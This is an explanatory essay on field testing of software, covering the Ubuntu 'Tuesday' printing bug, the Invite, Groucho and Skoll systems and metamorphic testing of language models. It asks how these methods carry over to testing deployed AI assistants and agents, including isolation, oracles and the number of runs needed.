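# Testing deployed AI systems in users' own environments: what carries over from software field testing and what does not

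## What field testing is and why software is tested after release

Field testing means running a program's test cases after its release, in the places where people use it, instead of in the developer's laboratory. Software engineers have published work on it since 1989, largely because people's computers differ in more ways than any laboratory can reproduce. Developers of AI systems have a related problem, because a chatbot's behavior depends partly on the files, settings and earlier conversations available to it. The same is true of AI agents, which act through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages.

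A printing fault from 2008 illustrates how a user's environment can contribute to a software failure. In *I am unable to print from open office*, abrianb (2008), a user of the Ubuntu operating system, reported that the office suite OpenOffice would not print on a Brother printer, although Firefox and other programs could. Several people replied that they had the same problem. Printing worked again on Friday, August 8, and stopped on Tuesday, August 12. The users suspected software updates and reinstalled drivers. One of them removed OpenOffice completely and reinstalled it, which seemed to help for a while. The following March, a user named Steve passed on his wife's complaint that OpenOffice never printed on Tuesdays.

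She was right. OpenOffice wrote the date into every document it sent to the printer. Brother's printing script made a temporary copy of the document and ran a utility, `file`, to identify its type. The utility checks files against a list of patterns, and jgallo had already reported an error in one of them in *file incorrectly labeled as Erlang JAM file*. The pattern should have matched a complete timestamp from a Tuesday in January 1991, which identifies a compiled Erlang program. Because nobody had marked the spaces as part of the pattern, `file` compared only the first three letters, "Tue". It therefore identified any document with those letters in the right position as an Erlang program, and the script did not print it.

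The failure occurred only when someone printed from OpenOffice on a Tuesday, using a certain kind of Brother printer and an affected version of `file`. OpenOffice itself was not at fault, so someone testing it alone would have found nothing wrong. Even the tester who checked Ubuntu's fix in June 2009 could reproduce only the utility's misidentification of the document and not the printing failure, probably because the tester owned a different Brother model.

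### Three ways of using the field

A test case is an input together with the conditions under which the program should receive it. Each test case needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the program passed. The oracle can be a rule, a known right answer or a person who inspects the output. A test condition is anything in the program's surroundings that can change the result, such as a setting, a stored file or the day of the week. Isolation means keeping a test from affecting the user's data, accounts or surroundings.

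The remaining standard terms come from *A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques*, in which Bertolino, Braione and colleagues reviewed 79 studies from 1989 to 2017 and found no consistent terminology. They define a production environment as any environment in which a program can be fully operational, including the hardware, operating system, libraries, sensors and network. The field is the set of all production environments for one program. For a phone app, that can mean millions of devices, all of which keep changing. Hardware may stay the same for years while battery level and network connection change by the minute.

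Bertolino and colleagues then sort the techniques by where the test runs and which copy of the program it uses. Ex vivo testing happens in the laboratory, with data from the field. Morán and colleagues, for example, sampled production data from a distributed data-processing program, repeated the same computation under different configurations, and treated any difference between the results as a bug. Offline field testing happens in the production environment, on a separate copy of the program. Hosek and Cadar built a system that replays the working program's activity on a shadow copy, which engineers can examine without disturbing the original. Online field testing uses the copy that is serving users, as when De Angelis and colleagues check the access rules of a web service while its server handles ordinary requests.

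Both realism and risk increase from ex vivo to offline to online testing. An ex vivo test cannot harm a user's system, but it covers only the conditions that somebody recorded. An offline test runs a separate copy of the program on the user's real machine. Using a copy gives some protection, but the copy can still write to a shared database or send a message unless the tester isolates it. An online test is the most realistic, but it can slow down or corrupt the work that the program is there to do.

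Most of the studies in the survey nevertheless used online testing, probably in part because of the kind of software they dealt with. Fifty-nine of the approaches were for programs on servers, where spare machines make copying and monitoring fairly easy. Only one was for mobile apps, although phones vary far more than servers do. Only eight of the 79 studies address privacy or security, and only five discuss whether users know about the tests or take part in them.

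The vocabulary is still in use. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, distinguishes ex vivo tests, which replay real-world data in-house, from in vivo tests, which are field tests proper. According to *Test Plan Generation for Live Testing of Cloud Services* (2025), testing in production "is becoming a necessity" in cloud computing, and the main difficulty is interference between the tests and real traffic.

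Researchers who evaluate AI, however, often mean something else by "field testing". *Reality Check* (2025) describes it as having hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system in a simulated, protected environment and report on what happened. A software field test, by contrast, usually takes place in a real environment, with inputs that a tester or a program made up.

### What laboratories miss

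Running tests on users' machines is troublesome, and hard to justify if more careful testing before release would catch the same faults. In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) went through 567 bug reports from plugins for the programming environment Eclipse, OpenOffice, and the web content manager Nuxeo, and studied 119 in detail. They judged that a sound testing process would have caught 30% of the faults in those 119 reports before release. They judged the other 70%, or 83 faults, extremely hard to find in-house, and gave four reasons.

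Sometimes developers could not have created the condition in the laboratory. The plugin EclipseLink silently ignored code containing lambda expressions, a feature added to Java only after the plugin's developers had finished testing. Only two faults were of this kind. In other cases, developers could have created the condition, but nobody knew it mattered because no specification mentioned it. Another plugin, for example, failed on folders whose names ended in a space. Developers can also be unaware of how the environment behaves. EclipseLink crashed under heavy load on one version of the software that runs Java programs, which reordered some operations in an undocumented way.

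The most common reason by far was combinatorial explosion, where each condition was known and easy to set up but there were too many combinations to try. In OpenOffice, changing a paragraph in the Verdana font to bold italics made any text in brackets disappear. Both the font and the format are ordinary, and a tester could have tried them together in a minute, but had no reason to pick that pair out of millions.

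The Verdana fault was in the minority because it needed nothing from the user's machine except the document. Of the 83 hard faults, 78% appeared only when something from the field was present, most often a file or database (49%) or a particular operating system (20%). Plugins, drivers and network connections made up the small remainder. This is the strongest argument for field testing, since users' machines already contain the combinations that a laboratory would have to assemble one at a time.

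The 70% figure needs more caution. The researchers classified the reports themselves, with two judging independently and the whole group discussing conflicts. "Extremely hard to find" is a judgment about hypothetical laboratory testing, and a reader could fairly object that a conscientious tester does try folder names with stray blanks. Three of the four researchers later co-wrote the survey of field testing, so they had a stake in the answer. The figure also covers only faults that had already slipped past the developers, not the much larger number that laboratories catch.

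A field test would not necessarily have found every fault that users ran into. In 53% of the hard cases, the program kept running and showed no sign of failure that a user could recognise without already knowing how it should behave. An automatic test that watches for crashes and error messages would have missed all of these. But where Gazzola and colleagues could count the steps needed to trigger a failure, three or fewer were enough in 77% of the cases once the machine was in the right state, so most of the difficulty lies in finding that state.

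A second study measured the distance between tests and use directly, without waiting for anything to break. Wang, Brun and Orso (2017), in *Behavioral Execution Comparison*, recorded what four Java programs did under their developers' own tests and what they did in use. If T is the set of behaviours that occur during testing and F the set that occur in the field, the share that testing missed is

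|F \ T| / |F|

that is, the behaviours found only in the field, divided by all those found in the field. The answer depends on what one counts as a behaviour. Counting statements, which are roughly single instructions in the source code, the tests missed 6.2% on average. Counting what the researchers call temporal invariants, they missed 52.6%.

An invariant here is a short sequence of methods that executed in immediate succession during some run, such as A then B, or A then B then C. A method is a named block of code that does one job. The two figures differ so much because a statement counts as covered once it has run, whatever ran before it, while an invariant records the order. A program with a hundred methods has ten thousand possible ordered pairs of methods and a million ordered triples. Most of these sequences never occur, but users produce far more of them than test writers expect.

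The clearest examples came from JetUML, an editor for software diagrams. Its tests always followed a copy with a paste, but users sometimes copied, then cut, then pasted. The tests had run the code for all three operations, though never in that order, so statement coverage showed no gap. Some users also chose Undo as their first action, which crashed the program. Of the measures the researchers applied, only the one based on order detected this case, and JetUML's developers fixed the defect. After the researchers added thousands of automatically generated tests across three of the programs, JetUML's suite still missed 76.7% of the invariants seen in use, compared with 80.5% before.

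Most orders of operations that the tests miss are harmless, so it is not alarming in itself that half of what users do is untested. The average also covers a wide range, from 24.3% for one program to 80.5% for JetUML. Only JetUML had actual users in the study, 83 people on an online master's course who drew diagrams for their projects. The other three programs were code libraries, which other programs use, and Wang and colleagues ran the test suites of projects that depend on them as a stand-in for field use. This is reasonable, but it compares one set of tests with another. JetUML's higher figure is more relevant to software that people operate directly.

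### What a deployed AI system consists of

The first question in testing an AI system is what is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications. The bottom layer of a system is the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. The next is the system prompt, standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's words. Many systems also have tools, such as a web browser or a means of running code, and a memory that carries notes from one session to the next. The last layer is the user's context, which consists of the conversation so far, any uploaded documents and any other user data the system gives the model.

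A change in any of these can change the output even if the weights stay the same. Someone who tests only the weights is in much the same position as the Ubuntu tester with the wrong printer.

Most chatbots run on the vendor's servers, and the user's computer does little more than display text. The vendor therefore controls the operating systems and drivers, which caused problems for OpenOffice, and can reproduce them at any time. The user's environment still includes the context, the connected accounts (a mailbox, a calendar, a code repository) and the people, including those who receive what an agent sends. This is a narrower environment than desktop software had, but the parts that remain are the hardest to copy.

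Models that run on a phone or laptop are closer to installed software. So are many open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights, whereas outsiders can use closed-weight models only through the developer's service. A downloaded model may run on chips, libraries and settings that its developer has never seen, so the older reasons for field testing apply to it almost unchanged. If a company hosts the same model on rented servers, its customers are in the same position as chatbot users.

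Conventional software and AI also differ in what a failed test proves. The Tuesday fault came back every Tuesday, and reproducing it once was enough to establish it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that a single failure of an AI system, such as a panda that an image classifier labels a gibbon, does not show that the system is defective, because testers can always find some counterexample. They need a statistical verdict based on many cases, which have to occur in the test in the same proportions as in use. The field is therefore a source of these proportions as well as of odd conditions that nobody thought of. The argument is weaker where a failure does serious harm. An error rate of one in 10,000 may be acceptable for photographs of animals, but over a hundred million conversations it amounts to 10,000 failures, and the rate does not show whether those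 were trivial.

### Four questions for every case

Tests as different as a printer check and a trial of an AI agent can be compared by asking the same questions about each, such as what the environment supplied that the laboratory lacked. In the printing case, the environment supplied a vendor's script, a faulty utility and a date.

A tester may be able to copy or restore only part of that condition. Steve attached a sample document to the bug report, and the tester could use it to make the utility fail on another machine, but copying the document did not copy the printer. A chat history is about as easy to copy as that document. A working mailbox is harder to copy, and nobody can copy the colleague who reads the mail or make that colleague forget a message.

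One user found that the computer's list of print jobs showed the failed ones as "completed", with no errors, so the only working oracle (the means of judging whether a result is correct) was a person waiting for the printout. Chatbots also often give wrong answers without any sign of an error, and the user may not know the right answer.

The OpenOffice users bore the risk themselves. They lost some time and had to export their letters to another format before printing them. When an AI agent being tested sends a real message or changes a real account, part of the risk falls on people who never installed the agent and may not know it exists.

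## Testing inside a running program: the Invite system

Most software tests create fresh objects, perform a few operations on them and check the result. A user's copy of the same program may have been running for weeks, with data left in memory by thousands of earlier operations. *Quality Assurance of Software Applications using the In Vivo Testing Approach* (2009), by Murphy, Kaiser and two colleagues at Columbia University, presents a way to test programs in that condition. It describes a system called Invite, which runs tests inside Java programs while people are using them.

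### From a method call to a logged result

Before the vendor ships the program, a programmer writes a companion test for each method worth testing, so a method called `add` gets a test called `testAdd`. A tool then instruments each of these methods, which means inserting a short piece of code into it. The vendor also sets a probability, ρ, for each method. The customer has nothing to do and would not normally notice the tests, although an administrator can change ρ or switch testing off.

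Once the program is in use, a test goes as follows:

1. The program calls an instrumented method, and Invite decides at random whether to test it. If ρ is 0.1%, about one call in a thousand triggers a test.
2. Invite forks the process, which means that it has the operating system make a second copy of the running program with the same contents in memory. This is quick, because the two copies share their memory until one of them changes something, and the system then duplicates only the part that changed.
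3. The original goes on with the user's work. Meanwhile the copy runs the test on the objects it has inherited, in whatever state they happen to be.
4. Invite logs whether the test passed and shuts the copy down.

The simplest example in the paper is a test that adds an item to a collection, removes it, and checks that the collection no longer contains it. A laboratory version would first create an empty collection. Invite's version instead uses the program's existing collection and the item the program was about to add.

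This small change matters for a program like OSCache, which stores copies of web pages so that a server doesn't have to rebuild them for every visitor. Under certain settings, OSCache could not delete an entry from the disk when the cache was full. A test that adds an entry, removes it and checks the result would therefore always pass on an empty cache but fail on a full one. Visitors would probably never notice the bug, because the pages would still look right.

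Writing a rule that holds in every state is harder than it looks. Murphy and colleagues say their example applies to Java's `ArrayList`, but an `ArrayList` can hold the same item twice. If the item is already there, adding a second one and removing one leaves one behind, and the test reports a failure although the program is working correctly. A tester who tried it only on empty lists would not discover this. The researchers do acknowledge in general terms that a failed test may point to a bug in the program, the test, or both.

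### Which bugs it can find

This kind of testing can find a bug only if three conditions hold. The test must pass in the laboratory, since otherwise the vendor would already know about the problem. The program must misbehave in some circumstances in the field. Finally, the test must fail in those circumstances, which is the hardest condition to meet because a program can go wrong in ways the test does not check.

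To see how often this might happen, Murphy and colleagues read bug reports for OSCache and two other open-source programs, the Apache Java Caching System (JCS) and the web server Apache Tomcat. They found five categories of defect that in vivo tests could catch. The right-hand column below adds a hypothetical AI assistant counterpart for each.

| Category | Example | Possible counterpart in an AI assistant |
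|---|---|---|
| The tester assumed a clean slate | JCS miscounts its entries by two when it is full | The assistant obeys an instruction in a new chat but loses it after 200 messages |
| Nobody tried the user's settings | OSCache ignores a new size limit if it is smaller than the one in the settings file | A user's standing instructions conflict with the operator's system prompt |
| The laboratory lacked the user's surroundings | An OSCache function works on the operating system Solaris 8 but not on Solaris 9, which came out later | A connected calendar changes its date format after the assistant's release |
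| A user's action leaves the program in an unexpected state | Trying to clear groups of entries that do not exist can lead to an error in OSCache | A user pastes in a document that contains instructions of its own |
| The fault appears only now and then | OSCache can fail if two commands to clear it arrive within the same millisecond | The same question gets a wrong answer once in a hundred attempts |

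### The evidence for Invite

The main experiment used three known defects in OSCache. The tests that came with the program did not cover the faulty methods, so the researchers asked a student who did not know the purpose of the study to write tests for them. The student's tests all passed in the laboratory. The student turned them into in vivo tests in less than an hour, and Invite then exposed all three defects in under two hours. The defect that needed a full cache appeared last. A similar experiment with JCS took less than an hour.

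This shows that the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence of what Invite would find in practice. The researchers knew where the defects were and instrumented the classes that contained them. Their own laboratory stood in for the field, with a driver program that added, fetched and removed random items. They reported no new bugs and did not measure how often a test fails when nothing is wrong.

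They also measured how much Invite slows a program. On a machine with two processor cores, 100,000 random cache operations took 1,062 milliseconds without Invite and 1,115 milliseconds with Invite and ρ at 0.1%, which they report as an overhead of 4.9%. Invite completed 39 tests in that run, or 34.9 a second. Murphy and colleagues conclude that one copy of a program can run over three million tests a day with a slowdown of about 5%.

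The figure of about 3.0 million tests a day comes from multiplying 34.9 tests a second by 86,400 seconds, but that rate was measured over only 1.1 seconds, while the program did nothing but call the cache as fast as it could. Software that sits idle overnight would run far fewer tests. The number also varies between programs. An earlier paper, *Using Runtime Testing to Detect Defects in Applications without Test Oracles* (Murphy and Kaiser, 2008), reported almost 700,000 tests a day at the same overhead for a program that does mathematical transformations. The low overhead also depended on running one test at a time on a spare core. When the researchers allowed three at once on a four-core machine, the overhead at the same ρ rose to 32.8%.

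### Keeping the test away from the user's data

A fork copies only the program's memory, so anything the test does to a database or over the network has real effects. Murphy and colleagues call this Invite's most critical limitation. As a partial remedy, they let the vendor write a clean-up routine for each class, which Invite runs after the test.

Groucho, a later system, tests the running program itself instead of a copy. *In vivo test and rollback of Java applications as they are*, by Bertolino, De Angelis and colleagues, explains that Groucho pauses the program's other threads (the strands of work it runs side by side), runs the test on the user's actual objects, undoes the test's changes, and lets the program continue. Groucho saves an object only when the test first touches it, which takes far less memory than duplicating the whole program. It also doesn't need the source code, because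 it can insert its hooks while the program is loading. By the definitions in the previous section, Invite does offline field testing and Groucho does online field testing.

With Invite, a mistake in the copy's memory disappears when the copy shuts down, whereas Groucho makes the user wait during the test, and a mistake in the rollback would leave the user's own data altered. The wait need not matter if tests are rare. With one test per 10,000 calls, a benchmark program took 15.97 seconds on average with Groucho and 15.95 without it. Across all users, the number of tests is roughly N × p × E, where N is the number of users, p the probability of a test and E the number of times each user's program calls the method. If 100,000 people each trigger a method 1,000 times a day, a probability of one in 10,000 still yields 10,000 tests a day, which is a good reason to share tests among many users'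 copies of the program.

Bertolino and colleagues tried Groucho on one of the OSCache defects and the JCS defect from the Invite study. This time a developer with more than ten years in industry wrote the OSCache tests, with instructions to cover all the relevant corner cases. All 23 tests passed in the laboratory because none of them filled the cache. The researchers then had Groucho run the tests on caches filled to random levels, with equal odds of being nearly empty, half full or nearly full. The fault appeared in 49 of 150 sessions, always with a full or nearly full cache. Real users' caches may fill differently, so they might encounter the fault much more or less often. The laboratory result is more useful than this failure rate, because it suggests that even a careful and experienced tester can overlook an ordinary state such as a full cache.

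Groucho has the same gap as Invite, however. It restores memory, and leaves files, databases and network traffic to the engineers. The survey of field testing by Bertolino and colleagues lists several other ways to isolate a test:

- **Duplication** in a separate virtual machine or a simulator, which protects more than a fork does but takes more work to set up.
- **A test mode**, in which parts of the program use stand-ins instead of the real database or service.
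- **Compensation**, which lets the effect happen and makes up for it afterwards, for example by paying a fee to the owner of a service.
- **Blocking**, which holds up anything that could interfere until the test is over.
- **Tagging**, which marks test data so that other components can tell it apart from real data.
- **Harmless tests**, written so that they have no side effects in the first place.

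Some researchers also propose labelling each component with how sensitive it is to testing, so that a test can check the label before using the component. The survey nevertheless describes isolation as "still largely open". Most of the approaches assume that isolation is already provided, and nobody had yet compared how much the different methods slow a program down.

### Copying a chat and copying a mailbox

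Isolation is easier for a chatbot that only exchanges text than it was for Java programs. The model's weights stay the same during a conversation, and the model computes each reply from the text it is given. Anyone who has that text, including the system prompt and any notes from the assistant's memory, can recreate the situation exactly by giving it to the same model with the same settings. This doesn't affect the user's conversation, and nothing has to run on the user's machine. The tester can make a thousand copies, or run the test a month later if the vendor still runs the same model.

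An Invite for chatbots would therefore be simple to build. When a user asks for a summary, for example, the service would copy the context with probability ρ, send an altered version to the model, compare the two replies, log the result and discard the extra reply. With one extra reply per test and a ρ of 0.1%, this would increase the computation used for summaries by about 0.1%. The remaining difficulty is privacy, since the copy would include whatever the user has written in the context.

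An agent's surroundings are harder to copy and restore. A tester can copy the messages in a mailbox into a test account, but the copy is out of date as soon as the next email arrives. Even opening a message may mark it as read or notify the sender. A bank account is a bigger problem. Its balance and past transactions are easy to copy, but a payment from the copy moves no money, and restoring a file cannot undo a payment from the original. Neither a fork nor a rollback affects the people who receive the agent's messages.

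Most of the methods in the survey have some equivalent for agents, but each has a gap. Engineers can replace the mailbox with a simulated one, but then they are testing the agent in an invented environment. They can tag a test email, but the tag helps only if every system and person that receives the email recognises it. Compensation might mean a refund or an apology, which the recipient may find inadequate. The most promising idea is probably to label tools by their sensitivity, so that a test may look up a meeting but not send an invitation. This protects outsiders, but it leaves the actions that can harm them untested.

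### Deciding whether a test has passed

Even a perfectly isolated test needs an oracle, and researchers have often neglected it. Of the 79 studies in the survey, 33 present no particular oracle, and only 20 of the other 46 explain how theirs works.

In *Testing Software in Production Environments with Data from the Field*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2022) adapted the existing tests of two Java libraries into "field-ready tests", which could use any suitable objects that a running program had produced. Because nobody could know in advance what those objects would be, the tests used general checks. They executed 64% of the faults that the original tests had missed but exposed only 33%, so about half of the faults they executed went undetected. Some of the objects may not have been the kind that triggers the fault. General checks are also easy to pass, since a rule such as "the result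 must not be empty" holds for many wrong results.

Some testers avoid the problem by looking only for crashes. In *Invivo Fuzzing by Amplifying Actual Executions*, Galland and Böhme (2025) fork a running program when it reaches a chosen function and feed the copies many altered inputs to see which ones crash them. When they applied this to the test suite of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, they rediscovered a serious vulnerability from 2022 and found a new one. A crash is an excellent oracle because testers can recognize it without knowing the right answer. It is of little use for a chatbot, which can give a wrong answer without crashing.

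Murphy and Kaiser had proposed a method better suited to this case in 2008. It was meant for programs whose correct output nobody knows, such as machine learning programs, and it used metamorphic relations, which are rules that link the outputs for two related inputs. For example, a program might watch a network for intruders by learning how often each byte value occurs in normal traffic. When a new packet arrives, nobody can say independently whether it should raise an alarm, because that depends on what the program has learned. But the program considers only how often each byte occurs, not the order, so if shuffling the bytes changes the verdict, the program has a bug. Running this test in the field has the further advantage that the program has learned from real traffic. The paper was a thesis plan, however, and Murphy and Kaiser had not yet run the experiments.

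A metamorphic relation is a rule that if the inputs x₁ and x₂ are related in a certain way, the outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂) must also be related in a certain way. For an AI assistant that can read a user's inbox, one relation might be that adding an unrelated email does not change the summary of another email.

Suppose a landlord emails to say that a boiler inspection has moved from Tuesday to Thursday at nine, and the assistant summarises this correctly. The tester then copies the context, adds a gardening newsletter to the copied inbox and asks for the summary again. If the assistant now gives the day as Friday, the date of a plant sale advertised in the newsletter, the relation has failed. The tester can detect this without knowing when the inspection is. In a real inbox, the test would cover combinations of emails that no tester would have thought of.

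The relation has weaknesses that the byte-shuffling test does not. The added email must be unrelated, because a second message from the landlord should change the summary. Two good summaries will rarely use the same words, so the test needs a way to judge whether they mean the same thing. The test also passes if the assistant gets the day wrong both times.

### Why one failure proves little

A language model also usually chooses its words partly at random, which was hardly a problem in Invite's tests for OSCache. The assistant might occasionally have written "Friday" even without the newsletter, so the tester has to compare the failure rate with the extra email to the rate without it.

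Suppose the assistant gets the summary wrong 1% of the time without the newsletter and 2% of the time with it. A single failure with the newsletter is poor evidence that the newsletter causes errors, because a failure is only twice as likely with it as without it. A hundred runs with the newsletter are also too few, because there is a 13% chance that none will fail, even at the 2% rate.

A standard formula gives the number of runs, n, that each condition needs:

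n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Using 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a nonexistent difference to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 1% and 2%, the result is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs per condition and 4,600 in all. The tester would expect around 23 failures without the newsletter and 46 with it. Larger differences take far fewer runs to detect, and about 100 per condition are enough to tell 1% from 10%.

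At the speed that Murphy and colleagues measured, Invite could run 4,600 tests in a little over two minutes. Replies from a language model take longer and cost more, but the number is still manageable. It matters more whether the runs use one inbox or many. Running one inbox 2,300 times in each condition shows how the newsletter affects that inbox. To learn how such emails affect users in general, a tester would run 2,300 different inboxes once in each condition, though averaging could hide an effect confined to a few people. Testers can choose between these designs only when they can copy the context. An agent that has to send a real message in each run cannot reasonably do so 4,600 times.

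### False alarms in tests of language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest trial of metamorphic testing on language models, reported in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from earlier work, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tasks included answering questions about a text and judging whether a review was positive. In one test, GPT-4 correctly answered that one sentence did not follow from another, but changed its answer when the researchers paraphrased the input.

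On average, 18% of the tests reported a violation. The researchers inspected more than 900 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults, so about 38% were false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software used in the study.

The most common cause of false alarms was the step that alters the input. One relation requires that a spelling mistake not change the answer, but the software changed "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" to "apitpul", which a person might not understand either. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The software sometimes failed to match two replies that both meant "unknown", and it treated "son" and "successor" as contradictory answers to the question of how Charles II was related to Charles I.

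Tests can also miss faults. When Cho and colleagues compared the results with known correct answers, they found that in about 27% of all tests the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held. In another 11%, the original answer was right and the metamorphic test flagged a problem that the known answer could not have revealed. These cases are the best argument for the method, although some will have been false alarms.

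Cho and colleagues repeated failed tests to learn whether the failures were due to randomness, rather than to filter out false alarms. They ran each of about 99,000 failed tests nine more times and found that 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems too generous, since the other 38% failed in half of their runs or fewer, and the researchers did not repeat the tests that had passed at first, some of which would presumably have failed on another try.

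The repeated runs also show that repetition does not filter out false alarms. Of the false alarms caused by a badly altered input, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. The input is still garbled each time the test is repeated, so a tester who trusted only the most consistent failures would keep many false alarms.

The models in this study are old, so the 18% violation rate is not a reliable estimate for current ones. The false alarms may be a more lasting problem because the test, not the model, causes many of them. If a better model made a tenth as many real mistakes while the number of false alarms stayed the same, false alarms would rise from 38% of all reports to about 86%. Better models can also write better paraphrases and compare answers more sensibly, which would lower that share.

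Another remedy is to make the relations more exact. *LGMT* (2026) derives its tests from formulas in formal logic, which specify exactly how the two inputs should be related before they are put into English. False alarms can still occur if the English drifts from the formula's meaning or the software misreads the model's answer. *LGMT* measures both by inspecting a random sample of reported violations and calculating the share that are false. This approach works for logic puzzles but not for deciding whether two emails are unrelated, because nobody has a formula for that.

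Even a genuine violation is harder to act on than a failed test in Invite. The full-cache failure led programmers to a particular line in OSCache. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same group as the 560,000 tests, points out that a developer can respond to a violation by changing the prompt or filtering the output, but the cause may lie somewhere in billions of parameters. In the boiler example, the developer could hide the rest of the inbox whenever the assistant summarises a single email. The summary would then give the right day for the inspection, but the model would still be liable to mix up two emails whenever a task required it to read both.

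## Spreading tests over many machines: Skoll and AI models on different servers

All the tests Invite runs in one copy of a program take place on one machine, with one operating system and one user's settings. Murphy and colleagues mention that Microsoft's Internet Explorer had over 19 trillion possible combinations of settings, and each user has only one of them at a time. Other researchers have therefore tried to divide the testing among many machines.

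Skoll, a system from the University of Maryland and Vanderbilt University, coordinates this kind of testing from a central server. Memon, Porter and colleagues tried it on Linux machines (*Skoll*, 2004). In a longer paper with the same title, Porter, Yilmaz and colleagues (2007) added Windows machines, which doubled the number of possible configurations.

### How Skoll chooses the next test

Before testing begins, the developers describe the program's configuration space, which is all the ways someone could set it up. They list the options, such as the operating system or whether to include a certain feature, and the possible settings for each. They also write down constraints, such as that a feature does not work with the smallest version of the program. A configuration assigns one setting to every option, and it is valid if it breaks no constraint. Eighteen options with two settings each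 would give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, configurations. In one of Porter and colleagues' models, 35 constraints reduced that number to about 164,000.

A volunteer registers a machine, installs Skoll's client program and can restrict which jobs the machine accepts. The client sends the server a description of the machine's operating system, compiler and hardware, and requests a job. The server picks a valid configuration of the software under test that suits the machine, then sends instructions for building and testing it. The client follows the instructions and returns the results.

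By default, the server picks configurations at random without repeating any. Developers can also make it react to the results. When a configuration fails, the server can next assign its nearest neighbours, the configurations that differ from it in a single option. If those fail too, it goes on to their neighbours, until it has mapped the region where the failure occurs. It can also stop assigning configurations with a known fault until somebody fixes it, or drop a test that fails everywhere. Separate software sorts the results into a decision tree. The tree might show that a certain error message appears only when one feature is on and another is off.

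### The ACE+TAO studies

Porter and colleagues applied Skoll to ACE+TAO, a package of over two million lines of code that lets programs on different computers communicate. About 40 core developers maintained it and made more than 400 changes a week. They already ran tests on over 100 machines around the world, but with little coordination.

The first study tested only whether ACE+TAO would compile. The first 500 or so of the 164,000 configurations all failed, so the researchers stopped and talked to the developers. The failures came from seven options whose code the developers had moved to another library, forgetting to check whether the options still worked. Removing these options left 178 valid configurations, of which 58 compiled. Of the 120 failures, 64 occurred because the developers, who did not fully know which options worked together, had left out a constraint that would have ruled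 those configurations out. The other 56 came from two errors in the code.

The second study ran 96 tests on the 58 working configurations with default settings. Of the 3,958 tests that compiled, 304 failed. Two of the tests should have failed on both Linux and Windows, but Linux tolerated a memory error that Windows did not, so testing only on Linux would have missed it.

In the third study, the researchers also varied six runtime settings with 648 combinations, which made 58 × 648 = 37,584 configurations and about 3.6 million test runs. Of these runs, 689,603 (19%) failed, but they produced only 458 different error messages, and several messages could share a cause. One serious bug made eight tests fail in 12,441 configurations, almost always when a certain option had one of its three settings. Ten configurations chosen at random would have had about a 98% chance of including that setting,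 so finding this bug did not require millions of tests, but it did require changing the default, which the developers' usual installation tests did not do.

Three other tests failed only because of the tests that had run before them. ACE+TAO failed to release some shared memory on Linux, and after enough tests the machine had none left. Porter and colleagues concluded that each test should start from a clean state and restore the machine afterwards. This would make results easier to interpret, but it would have hidden the leak. Murphy and colleagues point out that Skoll-style tests before deployment miss faults that appear only after a program has been running for a while. The leak was a fault of this kind, and Skoll found it by accident.

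Although the researchers designed Skoll for volunteers' computers, these results came from 25 workstations in laboratories at the University of Maryland. All the Linux machines ran the same version of Linux, and all the Windows machines ran the same version of Windows. The studies therefore show that a server can explore a large space of known options, but they provide little evidence about the unknown conditions on users' machines. The researchers left privacy and security for later, reasoning that ACE+TAO users were already used to downloading and testing the software.

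### Sharing tests among users' copies

*Distributed In Vivo Testing of Software Applications* (Chu, Murphy and Kaiser, 2008) combined Skoll's division of labour with tests inside running programs. Many installed copies share the tests, so each copy runs fewer and its user notices less of a slowdown.

Phones are an obvious place to try this. *Toward In-Vivo Testing of Mobile Applications* (Ceccato, Gazzola and colleagues, 2019) cites a report that there were already more than 24,000 distinct Android devices in 2015. The paper illustrates its proposal with an imaginary messaging app that opens the phone's camera app to take profile pictures. Even a much simplified model of the phones, camera apps, Android versions and settings has 288 valid configurations.

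Under the proposal, a component inside the app compares the phone's configuration with a list of those already tested. If the configuration is on the list, nothing happens. If it is valid but untested, the phone runs the relevant tests, ideally while nobody is using it. If it includes something missing from the model, such as a phone from a new manufacturer, the component also alerts the developers so that they can extend the model. Once a configuration passes, the other phones would receive the result and skip testing that configuration.

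To protect the user's data, the tests would run in an Android "managed profile", a feature that companies use to separate work apps from personal ones. The test copy of the app has its own memory and storage, and the profile's manager can deny it access to the internet or the telephone. Ceccato and colleagues acknowledge that complete isolation would defeat the purpose of the test, which is to use the phone's real surroundings.

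The proposal was still work in progress and had no results. Its list of tested configurations also depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the configuration model includes everything that matters, but nobody would have thought to include a folder name ending in a space, which caused one of the plugin failures described earlier. The second is that a fault appears every time its configuration is tested. One network fault in ACE+TAO appeared only now and then, and Porter and colleagues concluded that a single run per configuration might not be enough.

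### Why a million tests on one machine can miss a fault

Suppose a fault exists in 0.1% of environments. A tester who runs a million tests in one randomly chosen environment has at most a 0.1% chance of finding it. If the tester instead runs one test in each of 3,000 randomly chosen environments, and the fault always shows where it exists, the chance of finding it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

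More generally, let q be the share of environments with the fault, and s the share of test runs in those environments that reveal it. With one run in each of n environments, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/(qs). If the fault shows in only one run in ten, 3,000 environments give a 26% chance and the tester needs about 30,000. Testing each environment several times reduces the number of environments but increases the total number of tests:

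| Runs in each environment | Environments needed for a 95% chance | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 4,600 | 46,000 |
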